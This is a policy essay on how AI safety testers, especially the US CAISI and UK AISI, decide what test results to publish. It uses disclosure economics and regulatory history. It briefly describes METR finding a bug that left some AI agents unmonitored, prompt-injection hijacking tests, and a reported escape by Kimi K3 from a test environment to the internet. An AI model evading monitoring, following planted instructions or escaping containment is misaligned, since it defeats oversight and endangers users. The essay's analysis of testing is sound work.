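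Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many in the field think the program's agreements fall far short of that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this, but agrees that it has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Readers can judge the gap only because the evaluators were free to describe their terms.

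### Reporting trends without naming models

A tester can publish a trend for a group of models without saying which model got which score. NewsGuard did this with its monthly chatbot averages until August 2025. Averages are a poor substitute for named results for consumers. They may be more useful for hazard tests, because network operators need to know how fast attacks are improving and can prepare without a ranking of the most dangerous models.

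However, averages can reveal more than the tester intends. Suppose a report gives the average score of four companies' best models, and the average rises from 50% to 60% between March and June. If only one company released a new model in that time, anyone can work out that its score rose by 40 points (4 × 10). If the average covered only two companies, either one could calculate the other's score from its own.

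A tester could avoid this by including more models, reporting less often or giving ranges instead of exact figures. But there are few leading developers, so hiding their identities may require figures too vague for the warning to be much use.

### Publishing after a repair

Delaying publication can protect the public without keeping anything secret permanently. In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw commonly tells the maker privately and publishes the details later. Google's Project Zero normally gives the maker 90 days to release a fix. Without a deadline, the maker would have little reason to hurry.

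METR's first assessment inside Anthropic, in March 2026, shows how short a delay can be. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems the company uses to monitor its AI agents. METR found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR could later describe the bug publicly without helping anyone exploit it.

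How long a tester should wait before publishing depends on who has to install the repair. The tester could publish almost immediately after a company corrects a chatbot on its own servers, but should wait longer if users have to update their own copies. There may be no repair to wait for if the tester has found a way around an open-weight model's safeguards.

Delay also has drawbacks. METR's review of Anthropic's July models came out in November, about sixteen weeks after the date it assessed. That is longer than the three months Charnock and colleagues recommend between reports, although METR needed part of the time to do the work. A company that can keep asking for postponements can come close to blocking publication. An agreement can prevent this by setting a final publication date and requiring the evaluator to disclose any extension.

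### What the law lets developers cut

California and the European Union both regulate what developers publish about the dangers of their models, but they divide the information differently. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and a developer can be penalized up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. When large developers release a new model, they must also summarize their assessments of those risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

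SB 53 allows a developer to redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it redacted and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send their frameworks and their reports on individual models to the EU's AI Office, and may redact the model reports only where national security law requires it. They publish summaries of these documents only where the summaries are needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information or details whose release would weaken their safeguards. The code's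 section on publication does not require them to mark or explain what they have removed. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI began in August 2025, and it set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine them.

The European regulator therefore sees more than the public does, while Californians are more likely to know that something is missing. A law could combine these approaches by giving regulators the full document and requiring developers to explain each cut in the public version. Neither approach helps much if the original document is vague. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

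California's redaction rules also apply only to documents that developers publish themselves, so they do not limit what a company can cut from an outside evaluator's report. Illinois' SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues cite, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the audit covers whether they have complied with that law. METR tells readers that Anthropic removed most of its best evidence, and it can do so because its agreement with the company allows it. An evaluator with a weaker agreement might have to publish the same conclusions without mentioning the cuts.

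## How readers judge a tester that decides what to publish

METR could tell its readers that Anthropic had cut the evidence. But when a tester publishes nothing, readers have to guess why. The tester may have decided after seeing the result, which is called selective disclosure. Or it may have followed a publication rule, set before testing, that determines which kinds of result it will publish, whatever they show.

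### Why silence looks like bad news

Economists first worked out how to interpret silence by studying sellers. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) showed that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds about a product to be unfavorable. Suppose products have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and every seller knows its score and can prove it for free. If all the sellers stay silent, buyers assume the average, 50, so every seller with a higher score gains by publishing. The remaining products average 25, so sellers with scores above 25 publish too. This continues until only the seller with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing.

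Economists call this process unraveling. *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, a study of companies' earnings forecasts, credits the result to Milgrom and Grossman, who published similar arguments in the same year.

Unraveling stops early if silence may have an innocent cause. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without changing its earnings. In Dye's model, outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager has such information. Suppose one seller in four has never measured its product and cannot prove this. Sellers who know they score below 33 then do better by staying silent. They make up another quarter of all sellers and average about 17, while the unmeasured products average 50. Buyers therefore value a silent seller's product at about 33, even if its actual score is 10.

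Real audiences are sometimes less suspicious than the theory assumes. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* models investors who interpret silence too favorably, which reduces the pressure on companies to disclose. Silence can also be a sign of confidence. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a study in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while those rated just below them disclosed theirs to stand out from worse ones.

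### How a government tester differs from a salesman

Readers know that a salesman wants to look good, so they know which results he would hide. A government tester's motives are harder to read. It might withhold a bad result to protect an important American company, or a good result that would embarrass officials who had already restricted the model. Bond and Zeng argue that silence is safest for someone who does not know which result the audience wants. A tester that has to keep developers, the White House and foreign allies happy often doesn't know this.

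Milgrom's buyers also know that the salesman has the information. The public may not know that a government test took place or, if the model is unreleased, that the model exists.

The salesman can publish freely, but publishing a hazard result may help an attacker or break the law. The salesman may stay silent, but he cannot lie, because buyers can check whatever he shows them. Hardly anyone can check a statement about a classified test, so readers may still have doubts after the tester makes one.

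A government tester's silence is therefore weaker evidence of bad news than a salesman's. This spares an honest tester some unfair suspicion, but it makes selective disclosure harder to detect.

### Withholding by result or by rule

Suppose 30% of models have a serious flaw. One tester looks at each result and withholds 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Another follows a rule under which it withholds 90% of both. The table shows what happens to 100 models.

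| | Tester chooses by result | Tester follows a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models, result withheld | 27 | 27 |
| Sound models, result withheld | 7 | 63 |
| Chance of a flaw, given silence | 79% | 30% |
| Flawed models, result published | 3 | 3 |
| Sound models, result published | 63 | 7 |
| Chance of a flaw among published results | 4.5% | 30% |

When the selective tester stays silent, the chance of a flaw is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. Under the rule, it is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.63), or 30%, which is what readers assumed at the start. Silence multiplies the odds of a flaw by the withholding rate for bad results divided by the rate for good ones, so readers learn nothing from it when the two rates are equal, however high they are. Readers therefore have much more reason to distrust the selective tester, even though it publishes 66 results and the other tester publishes ten.

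Readers might even notice that the tester is selective. Ten published results in a row without a serious flaw would be very unlikely from a tester following the rule (0.7¹⁰, or about 3%) but quite likely from the selective tester (about 63%). But readers would first need to know that 30% of models have serious flaws, and for hazards the tester may be the only one who knows that.

A selective tester can also reduce suspicion by not saying which models it has tested. If it had tested only half of the 100 models, those without published results would include 50 untested ones, and the chance that a model without published results has a flaw would fall from 79% to about 43%.

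A sensible tester would choose what to withhold by subject rather than withhold nine results in ten at random. It might, for example, publish every result about accuracy and privacy and none about chemical weapons. Readers would then learn nothing about a model's chemistry results from the tester's silence, because it would have withheld them whatever it found. Withholding results by subject can therefore preserve the trust that readers would lose if the tester decided based on what it found.

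Withholding all results on a dangerous subject also protects the secrets better than withholding only the failures. If an institute announced only which models had passed its chemical weapons test, anyone who knew which models it had tested, including attackers, could work out which had failed.

A strict rule's main drawback is that it prevents warnings. UK AISI could not have told network operators about Mythos Preview if it had promised to publish nothing about cyberattacks. A rule can avoid this problem by requiring the tester to publish every model's overall score but no transcripts. This would suit cyber tests better than biology tests, where even a score may help an amateur choose a model.

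Any rule that decides what to publish by subject also needs firm boundaries, because some tests, such as DualChem, concern both weapons and product safety. If officials can choose the category after seeing the result, they can move embarrassing consumer results into the secret category. Even if they did this to only six results out of 100, all six would be bad, so a reader who noticed that one of them was missing would be right to assume it was bad.

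Readers therefore need a way to check that the tester is following its rule. If they think there is a 50% chance that it secretly chooses what to publish by result, as in the table, silence raises their estimate of a flaw from 30% to about 44%. Before each test begins, the tester could register the test, its category and what will be published. If a test's existence is secret, an inspector with a security clearance could compare the register with the results and report publicly whether officials had changed any category afterwards.

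### One institution with two reputations

An institution that tests for hazards and also rates consumer products has more to lose from selective disclosure, because readers who doubt one kind of work can come to doubt the other. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that an institution protects developers. An institution that does so would stay silent after 90% of its hazard tests. A candid one would withhold results only for safety reasons, which apply to 45% of tests. Each silence doubles the odds that the institution protects developers. After three silences, the chance rises from 20% to 67%.

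Suppose the institution now gives a chatbot a passing grade. Assume that 30% of chatbots have a serious fault, that a candid institution passes only the sound ones, and that a protective one passes them all. Before the three silences, readers would have put the chance that this chatbot has a serious fault at about 8%. Afterwards they would put it at 22%, not far below the 30% for an untested chatbot. The rating has lost most of its value, even though the people who produced it may have done nothing wrong.

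A strict rule of silence about hazard results would prevent this, because both candid and protective institutions would have to follow it. Readers could then judge the consumer ratings on their own record.

Trust in one job can also spread to the other. An institution that wanted to protect the companies that lend it unreleased models would rarely give them bad public ratings. If an institution does give them bad ratings, readers have good reason to think it is also candid about the hazard results they can't see. This is an advantage of combining the two jobs, but only if the institution publishes some harsh ratings.

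Requiring the institution to publish either everything or nothing about each model would be a mistake. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Beyer and Dye on a manager who has two pieces of information about a company. If the law bans half-truths, a manager who wants to hide one piece may have to stay silent about both. Similarly, under an all-or-nothing rule, an institution that keeps a result about weapons secret could also have to withhold a harmless result about voting questions.

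To keep its reputation for hazard testing distinct from its reputation for consumer ratings, the institution would need a separate publication rule for each. It would also need to publish the ratings on fixed dates, which its hazard staff should have no power to delay. Bank regulators do something similar when they publish stress-test results on a schedule but keep routine examinations confidential. By contrast, when CAISI stopped publishing a type of report it had published before, without explanation, readers could reasonably wonder whether the results had influenced the decision.

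### How people respond to official secrecy

These calculations assume that readers think carefully about silence. Experiments on foreign policy suggest that people often give secret information too much credit. In three experiments, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, found that people thought information was better when they believed it was or had been secret.

In the first experiment, 97 Americans recruited online acted as State Department advisers. They read one favorable and one unfavorable fact about each of four foreign politicians, and rated from one to five whether the United States should support each politician. The average rating was 3.01 when the favorable fact was labelled secret and 2.53 when the unfavorable one was, according to *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), a press account of the research.

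In the second, 56 students read two real government papers from 1995 about a sale of fighter jets. The researchers told them that one paper had been secret and the other had always been public, and varied which one they called secret. On an 11-point scale, the students rated the quality of the "secret" papers 7.46 on average, compared with 6.93 for the "public" ones (Richey 2013, *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*).

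The third experiment used a 1978 memo about selling jets to Taiwan. People who thought the memo had been secret also considered the decisions based on it wiser, as the researchers explained in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*

The first two samples were small, and the students' ratings differed by only about half a point. Dick Heuer, commenting on Richey's article, questioned whether this is a bias, since secret reports may be more accurate than public ones. The objection is fair when readers cannot check the facts themselves, but a secret label becomes a poor guide to quality if officials classify documents too freely.

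The participants could read the documents, which the public cannot do with a classified AI test. The results may therefore be most relevant to officials with security clearances, who might trust a classified benchmark more than the same benchmark in a public report.

People can value secret information and still dislike having information kept from them. Myrick's *Why So Secretive?* (2020) reports three experiments from November 2018, each with 1,000 American adults. Participants read about invented foreign crises in which the government either disclosed its intervention to the public or kept it secret, then rated their approval on a seven-point scale. Secrecy lowered approval by about 0.6 points in the first two experiments. In the third, participants in the secrecy group also read that military experts thought secrecy would not affect the outcome, and approval fell by 0.9 points.

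Once participants learned whether the intervention had worked, the penalty for secrecy shrank to between 0.2 and 0.5 points, while success raised approval by about 1.2 points. An AI tester can't count on the same forgiveness, because when a hazard test helps prevent an attack, the public sees nothing happen and can't tell whether the test made any difference.

The reason for secrecy matters too. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* describes an experiment that varied the government's justification for negotiating in secret. People accepted secrecy more readily when it protected sensitive information than when it helped the government avoid criticism at home. If the same is true of AI, an institute that withholds a method would do better to explain that criminals could copy it than to give no reason, as the White House did with its testing framework.

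Governments can also release secrets selectively to win support. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two experiments on nationally representative samples and argues that statements from unnamed officials can increase support for military force because people infer that the policy will succeed. Much of the public case for suspending Fable 5 also came from unnamed officials. They may have persuaded some people who could not check the evidence, but Anthropic could respond publicly, and more effectively than a foreign target of a covert operation usually can.

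None of these experiments was about AI. Their results probably apply more to hazard tests, which also involve national security, than to consumer ratings, which people can compare with their own experience of a chatbot.

### Whom Americans want to test AI

Pollsters have asked directly about AI testing, but their results offer little evidence about secrecy. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey from spring 2025 in which American adults could give more than one answer about who should test AI systems for safety before release. Independent experts were chosen by 72%, the government by 48% and each company by 37%. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar order in October 2026, when people could name up to three bodies they trusted to regulate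 AI. In that poll, 48% named independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies.

Despite this preference for outsiders, 59% of the 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June for AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) supported government tests for national-security risks, while 23% opposed them. Asked to choose, 65% preferred required reviews and 22% voluntary ones. ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) found in May that 81% of 750 Republican voters said the government should be able to delay a model that national security experts judged a serious cyber or biological threat. AIPI and ARI are advocacy groups, so their choice of questions calls for some caution, although AIPI gave respondents arguments for and against testing.

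Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) provides the strongest support for publication. In its survey of 1,690 adults, taken a week after the suspension of Fable 5, 89% wanted to require companies to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems. The question did not mention that some results could help an attacker, so the answers don't show whether people would accept secrecy for weapons tests. Asked whom they trusted more to judge whether Fable 5 was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation.

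Readers would be less likely to trust a tester that seems close to the AI industry. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Closeness to the White House could make trust in a tester partisan. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. If trust in an official tester also depends on which party holds the presidency, the tester could lose one party's confidence after an election without changing its tests.

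## What the American and British institutes have published and withheld

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but had published only about five reports. Some accounts mistake the first figure for the number of published reports. The British institute also withholds results, but it regularly publishes findings about named American models. CAISI has not made an American model the main subject of a public report since 2024.

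### The American record up to May 2026

In late 2024 the two governments' institutes, which both still had "Safety" in their names, jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development, but not what the models told ordinary users. NIST's list of the center's announcements, which runs to December 2026, shows no later report devoted to an American model. The main subjects since then have all come from Chinese companies, with American models included only for comparison.

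| Date | Main subject | What the testers examined | Results on censorship or political slant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (with the British institute) | Biology, hacking, software development | No |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Performance, cost, security, adoption | Yes |
| November 2025 (date of test) | Kimi K2 Thinking | Hacking, software, science, mathematics | Yes |
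| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics, cost | No |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, hijacking of agents, safeguards | No |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Hacking | No |

The 2025 DeepSeek report came closest to a consumer evaluation. CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*. It also looked at censorship. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* said that censorship and weak security might harm consumers, among others. Two months later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and again scored how closely the model's answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

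Those scores describe text an ordinary user would read. But CAISI produced them to assess a foreign rival, and it has published no similar report on whether American chatbots mislead their users.

CAISI's next report, published in May 2026, scored DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks but no longer included results on political censorship (CAISI, 2026). It estimated that the model was about eight months behind American models, while DeepSeek's own figures put the gap at about two months.

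Hidden questions may explain part of that disagreement. On SWE-bench Verified, whose problems are public, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%, so the gap grew from 7 points to 34. Some of that growth could be because PortBench is harder, since good models all score near the top on an easy test. But a company that quotes only public benchmarks can give a flattering picture of its models.

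CAISI had also committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did worst. The commitment did not settle whether CAISI would publish the results, as a full publication rule would.

### The June 2026 halt

On 9 June 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause was to last while officials implemented Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI would keep testing and sharing its results inside the government.

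The *Journal*'s unnamed sources described growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, as well as a dispute over jurisdiction. Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and the *Journal* called the order a win for him and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Some other officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

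The security concern is a good reason to withhold some results on unreleased American models, which outsiders cannot test for themselves. It is a weak reason to withhold the kind of work CAISI has published. The center's most recent reports gave scores for Chinese models that anyone could download, and did not describe methods of attack. An instruction to withhold only results on unreleased models would have addressed the concern without stopping other publications.

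On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish again. His office published the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He opposed a blanket halt but not all secrecy, since he supported the administration's security aims and asked for publication only "to the extent possible".

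### What came out afterwards

Seventeen days later, CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The full report is dated 8 July, when CAISI finished the work, but it gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so it was still being edited on the day of its release.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more detailed than the May report. On ExploitBench, the test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The assessment gave Mythos Preview's exact score five weeks after the *Journal* had linked the pause to fears about Mythos, so whatever worried officials in June did not stop CAISI from publishing that score.

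The center instead kept private its 30 malicious hacking requests, its biology questions and its tests of whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent. It described the biology questions in two sentences, one of which explains that the test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct. This limits what can be concluded from the result, since a model that confidently made things up would look dangerous. It also makes the result safer to publish, because an amateur could not use it to find the model with the most reliable advice.

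GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten requests to build an exploit for no stated purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

The hijacking results matter to consumers as well as to security agencies, because anyone who lets an AI agent read their email faces the risk being tested. In these tests, the model worked as an assistant with simulated email, calendars and documents, some of which contained hidden instructions from an attacker. None of the publicly available attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but it was less resistant than the American models to attacks that CAISI's automated system tailored to each model.

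On 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model a week earlier and had said it would release the weights by 27 July. Defenders therefore had a short warning before anyone could run a private copy.

According to NIST, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never gained the ability to run any code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in. The strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

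The joint assessment was narrow, partly because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and the testers called it preliminary. They estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. They used both public and private benchmarks and reported some American results only as group averages. They gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI had published 21.4% six days earlier, and they did not explain the difference. The gap is too small to change the ranking, but readers tracking progress between reports would need to know whether the model, the settings or the scoring had changed.

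These two reports show the halt did not last, at least for Chinese models. The first came out 38 days after the *Journal*'s story, though the halt may have begun earlier. Officials may have lifted it, exempted Chinese models, or started approving reports individually, and no public document shows which. The timing and Budd's emphasis on China suggest the letter might have helped, but nothing proves it.

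CAISI has still published nothing devoted to an American model. An exemption for Chinese models would explain this, but habit would explain it equally well, because CAISI published no such report in the year and a half before the halt.

### The missing censorship results

On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, objected in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study both and publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna asked Lutnick to explain the halt by 1 September and to say whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

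Khanna was right about the gap, but the June halt did not cause it, because CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, had no censorship results either. Khanna also assumes in the letter that the center has findings and refuses to release them. The center may have stopped running the tests, and outside readers cannot tell which is true. Lack of space is an unlikely reason for the omission, since the GLM-5.2 report ran to 21 pages.

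There is no obvious security reason to withhold these results. Reporting that a chatbot repeats a government's propaganda does not help anyone build a weapon, and it might help millions of people choose a chatbot. If CAISI had such results, withholding them would be much harder to defend than withholding a biology question.

Khanna also cited reports that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment in August and reached the open internet. The July assessment measured how well the model could attack a network when told to, but not whether it would break out of a test without being asked. Readers of the joint report would therefore have had no warning of this.

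The center still publishes some of its work, so the Associated Press was too broad in reporting in November that it had "stopped publishing its research". NIST's list includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in mid-August, and later guidance on how to prepare for incidents during the training and testing of AI. The center is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The public can read how the American government thinks a hazard test should work, but not what the tests of American models have found.

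### Who controls the center

Cairncross does not work for the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. In April, the White House had already removed the center's head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns took the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

Chris Fall, the next director, was in charge when the center signed its May agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the center had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's priorities. Fall left in July after three months. A Commerce spokesperson called this a resignation, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), but one of Khanna's questions refers to reports that the White House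 had forced Fall out. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and the center still had no permanent head in November.

White House control became more direct in the autumn. On 4 October, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Eight days later, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three senior officials would move from the center to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited those two to help manage the center. If that is right, Cairncross already had that invitation when he told CAISI to stop publishing.

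Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center reports informally to the White House, according to the story ABC News carried on 8 November. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please technology companies. Others think working closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

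The second view has some merit, because independence had not given CAISI much influence. Transformer reports that Fall's office seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government suspended it in June, but that the results had little effect on the decision. The White House may at least listen to officials who report to it.

There is no public example of the White House changing one of the center's findings. But an informal reporting line is harder to check than a formal one, because it may not leave a written order. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center, and instead referred to the new force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned.

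### What the British institute does differently

UK AISI has also published hazard tests of named American models. In the spring it reported how often Claude Mythos Preview succeeded and how many steps it completed, and later in the year it ran the same kind of test on OpenAI's newest models. Its reports on Chinese models are therefore part of a wider series, whereas CAISI has published little besides its reports on Chinese models.

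The British institute still decides what to release. In July AISI published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it chose because each might have been the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out. The same article drew on internal tests from 2025. AISI therefore publishes some results months late and as part of a trend, and may never publish others. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also shows the general direction, but readers cannot learn from a trend what the institute found in a particular model.

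The July article also announced that the institute would test Kimi K3 in the same way once the weights were public. Announcing a test in advance is useful because readers can notice if the result never appears and ask about it.

Developers have published other British findings in their system cards, the documents in which a company describes a model's abilities and risks. According to Transformer, the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is some evidence that the British testers found more vulnerabilities, but it is not conclusive, because CAISI could have reported some in confidence and the companies choose what goes on the cards.

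The British institute publishes despite its close ties to the security services. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. An American official could fairly argue that these connections make publication safer, since people who know what an attacker needs can remove it before a report comes out.

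The institute does little work on consumer questions. Its remit, narrowed in February 2025, excludes bias and freedom of speech, and its study of chatbots and voters was not a regular rating of named products.

CAISI's stated role leaves even less room for evaluating consumer products for the public. NIST describes the center as industry's main contact in the government for testing commercial AI. Nobody has the equivalent job for users. The closest is the center's agreement to help evaluate AI tools that federal agencies buy, which serves the government as a customer.

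### The dispute over who tests first

UK AISI can report on American models before release only if American companies provide them. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to a *Politico* story cited in Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House had asked both companies not to give the new models to the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office.

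A senior American official defended the policy on the ground that "they're American companies", and said it applied to every new frontier model. A government understandably wants to see its own companies' most dangerous products first. If a model had an ability that nobody expected, American agencies would want to know before an ally did.

How much British testers lose depends on how long the American tests take. Once a model is on sale, they can test it through an ordinary account, but by then a bad result can no longer delay the release, and they may for a time go without the version that has its safeguards switched off. UK AISI continued to test American models after the request, and later ran OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest range with the cyber safeguards disabled.

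When a British test comes late, the public may lose more than the British government does. UK AISI can still learn what it needs to know a few weeks later. But CAISI does not publish reports devoted to American models, so in the meantime nobody outside the two governments and the company has an official assessment to read.

### Money and staff

In November 2026, ABC News reported that CAISI's budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer had reported in July that CAISI had about $15 million for the year and that the British institute had almost six times as much. Transformer's figure for CAISI is higher because it includes $5 million from a federal technology fund, half of a $10 million loan that covers two years. Both reports imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

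Transformer also reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as its American counterpart. Based on those figures, the British institute can spend up to twice as much per employee. This matters because good engineers are expensive and a single thorough test can use 100 million tokens.

CAISI's small budget helps explain why it tests few models in depth and covers few subjects, but it explains less well why CAISI keeps finished work unpublished. CAISI released the GLM-5.2 report only nine days after completing it. A report on an American model would take longer because the company would want to check it for trade secrets, but testing would still account for most of the expense.

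### What two institutes can and cannot tell

The institutes differ in their budgets, in how stable their leadership has been, in how openly their governments intervene and in whose companies they test. Most leading models are American, so UK AISI usually reports on foreign companies, and CAISI's public reports have been about foreign companies too. Both governments may be reluctant to publish bad news about their own industries, and the British institute may look more candid because it has less of that news to publish. Any of these four differences could explain the contrast between the two records, but two institutes are too few to tell which differences matter.

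Changes within one institute are better evidence. When CAISI stopped publishing in June, there was no report of a sudden cut in its budget or staff. It had received an instruction from political officials, so political control was the immediate cause of the halt. Because the officials acted amid concern about security, the halt still does not show whether political control matters apart from the need for secrecy. The missing censorship results might have shown this, since secrecy has no obvious purpose there, but they were already missing before the halt, and a shortage of staff could also explain their absence.

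The British record counts against the explanation that secrecy drives out consumer work. Ministers narrowed UK AISI's remit in 2025, and it kept publishing a good deal about hacking. An institute can be fairly open and still pay little attention to whether chatbots give people accurate answers if its government has told it to concentrate on something else.

The British institute's move to the Cabinet Office may be a better test of political control, because it brings the institute closer to the prime minister without changing whose models it examines. UK AISI has kept publishing named results since the government announced the move in July, but those results concerned American and Chinese companies, and none would have embarrassed the British government.

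## Older institutions that kept secrets and published findings

CAISI and UK AISI are a few years old. Other bodies have combined secret work with published findings for longer, and outsiders have had time to catch some of their mistakes. The closest comparisons are the Federal Reserve, the US nuclear regulator, a British laboratory that examined Huawei's equipment, and NIST itself, which wrote cryptographic standards with the NSA's help.

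### The Federal Reserve's secret ratings and public stress tests

The Federal Reserve rates the finances and management of the large banks it supervises, and a bank may not publish its rating. The secrecy encourages banks to be frank with examiners. It also reduces the risk of a run, in which depositors hear that a bank is weak and cause it to fail by withdrawing their money.

During the 2008–09 financial crisis, investors could not tell which banks had the largest mortgage losses, so they assumed the worst, according to Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*. Michael Barr, now a Fed governor, worked at the Treasury at the time. Regulators responded with a stress test, which estimates what a bank would lose in an imagined severe recession. They tested 19 of the largest banking companies and published each company's results on 7 May 2009. Ten had to raise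 a total of $75 billion. Nine found private investors within six months, and only one needed the Treasury's promised backstop capital.

The Fed took a few years to begin publishing its stress test results regularly. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner explain in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2015) that the Fed published no results for individual banks from its 2011 review, although some banks revealed that it had objected to their plans for paying shareholders. It began publishing each bank's results in 2012, and in 2013 it also began naming the banks whose plans it had objected to and giving brief reasons.

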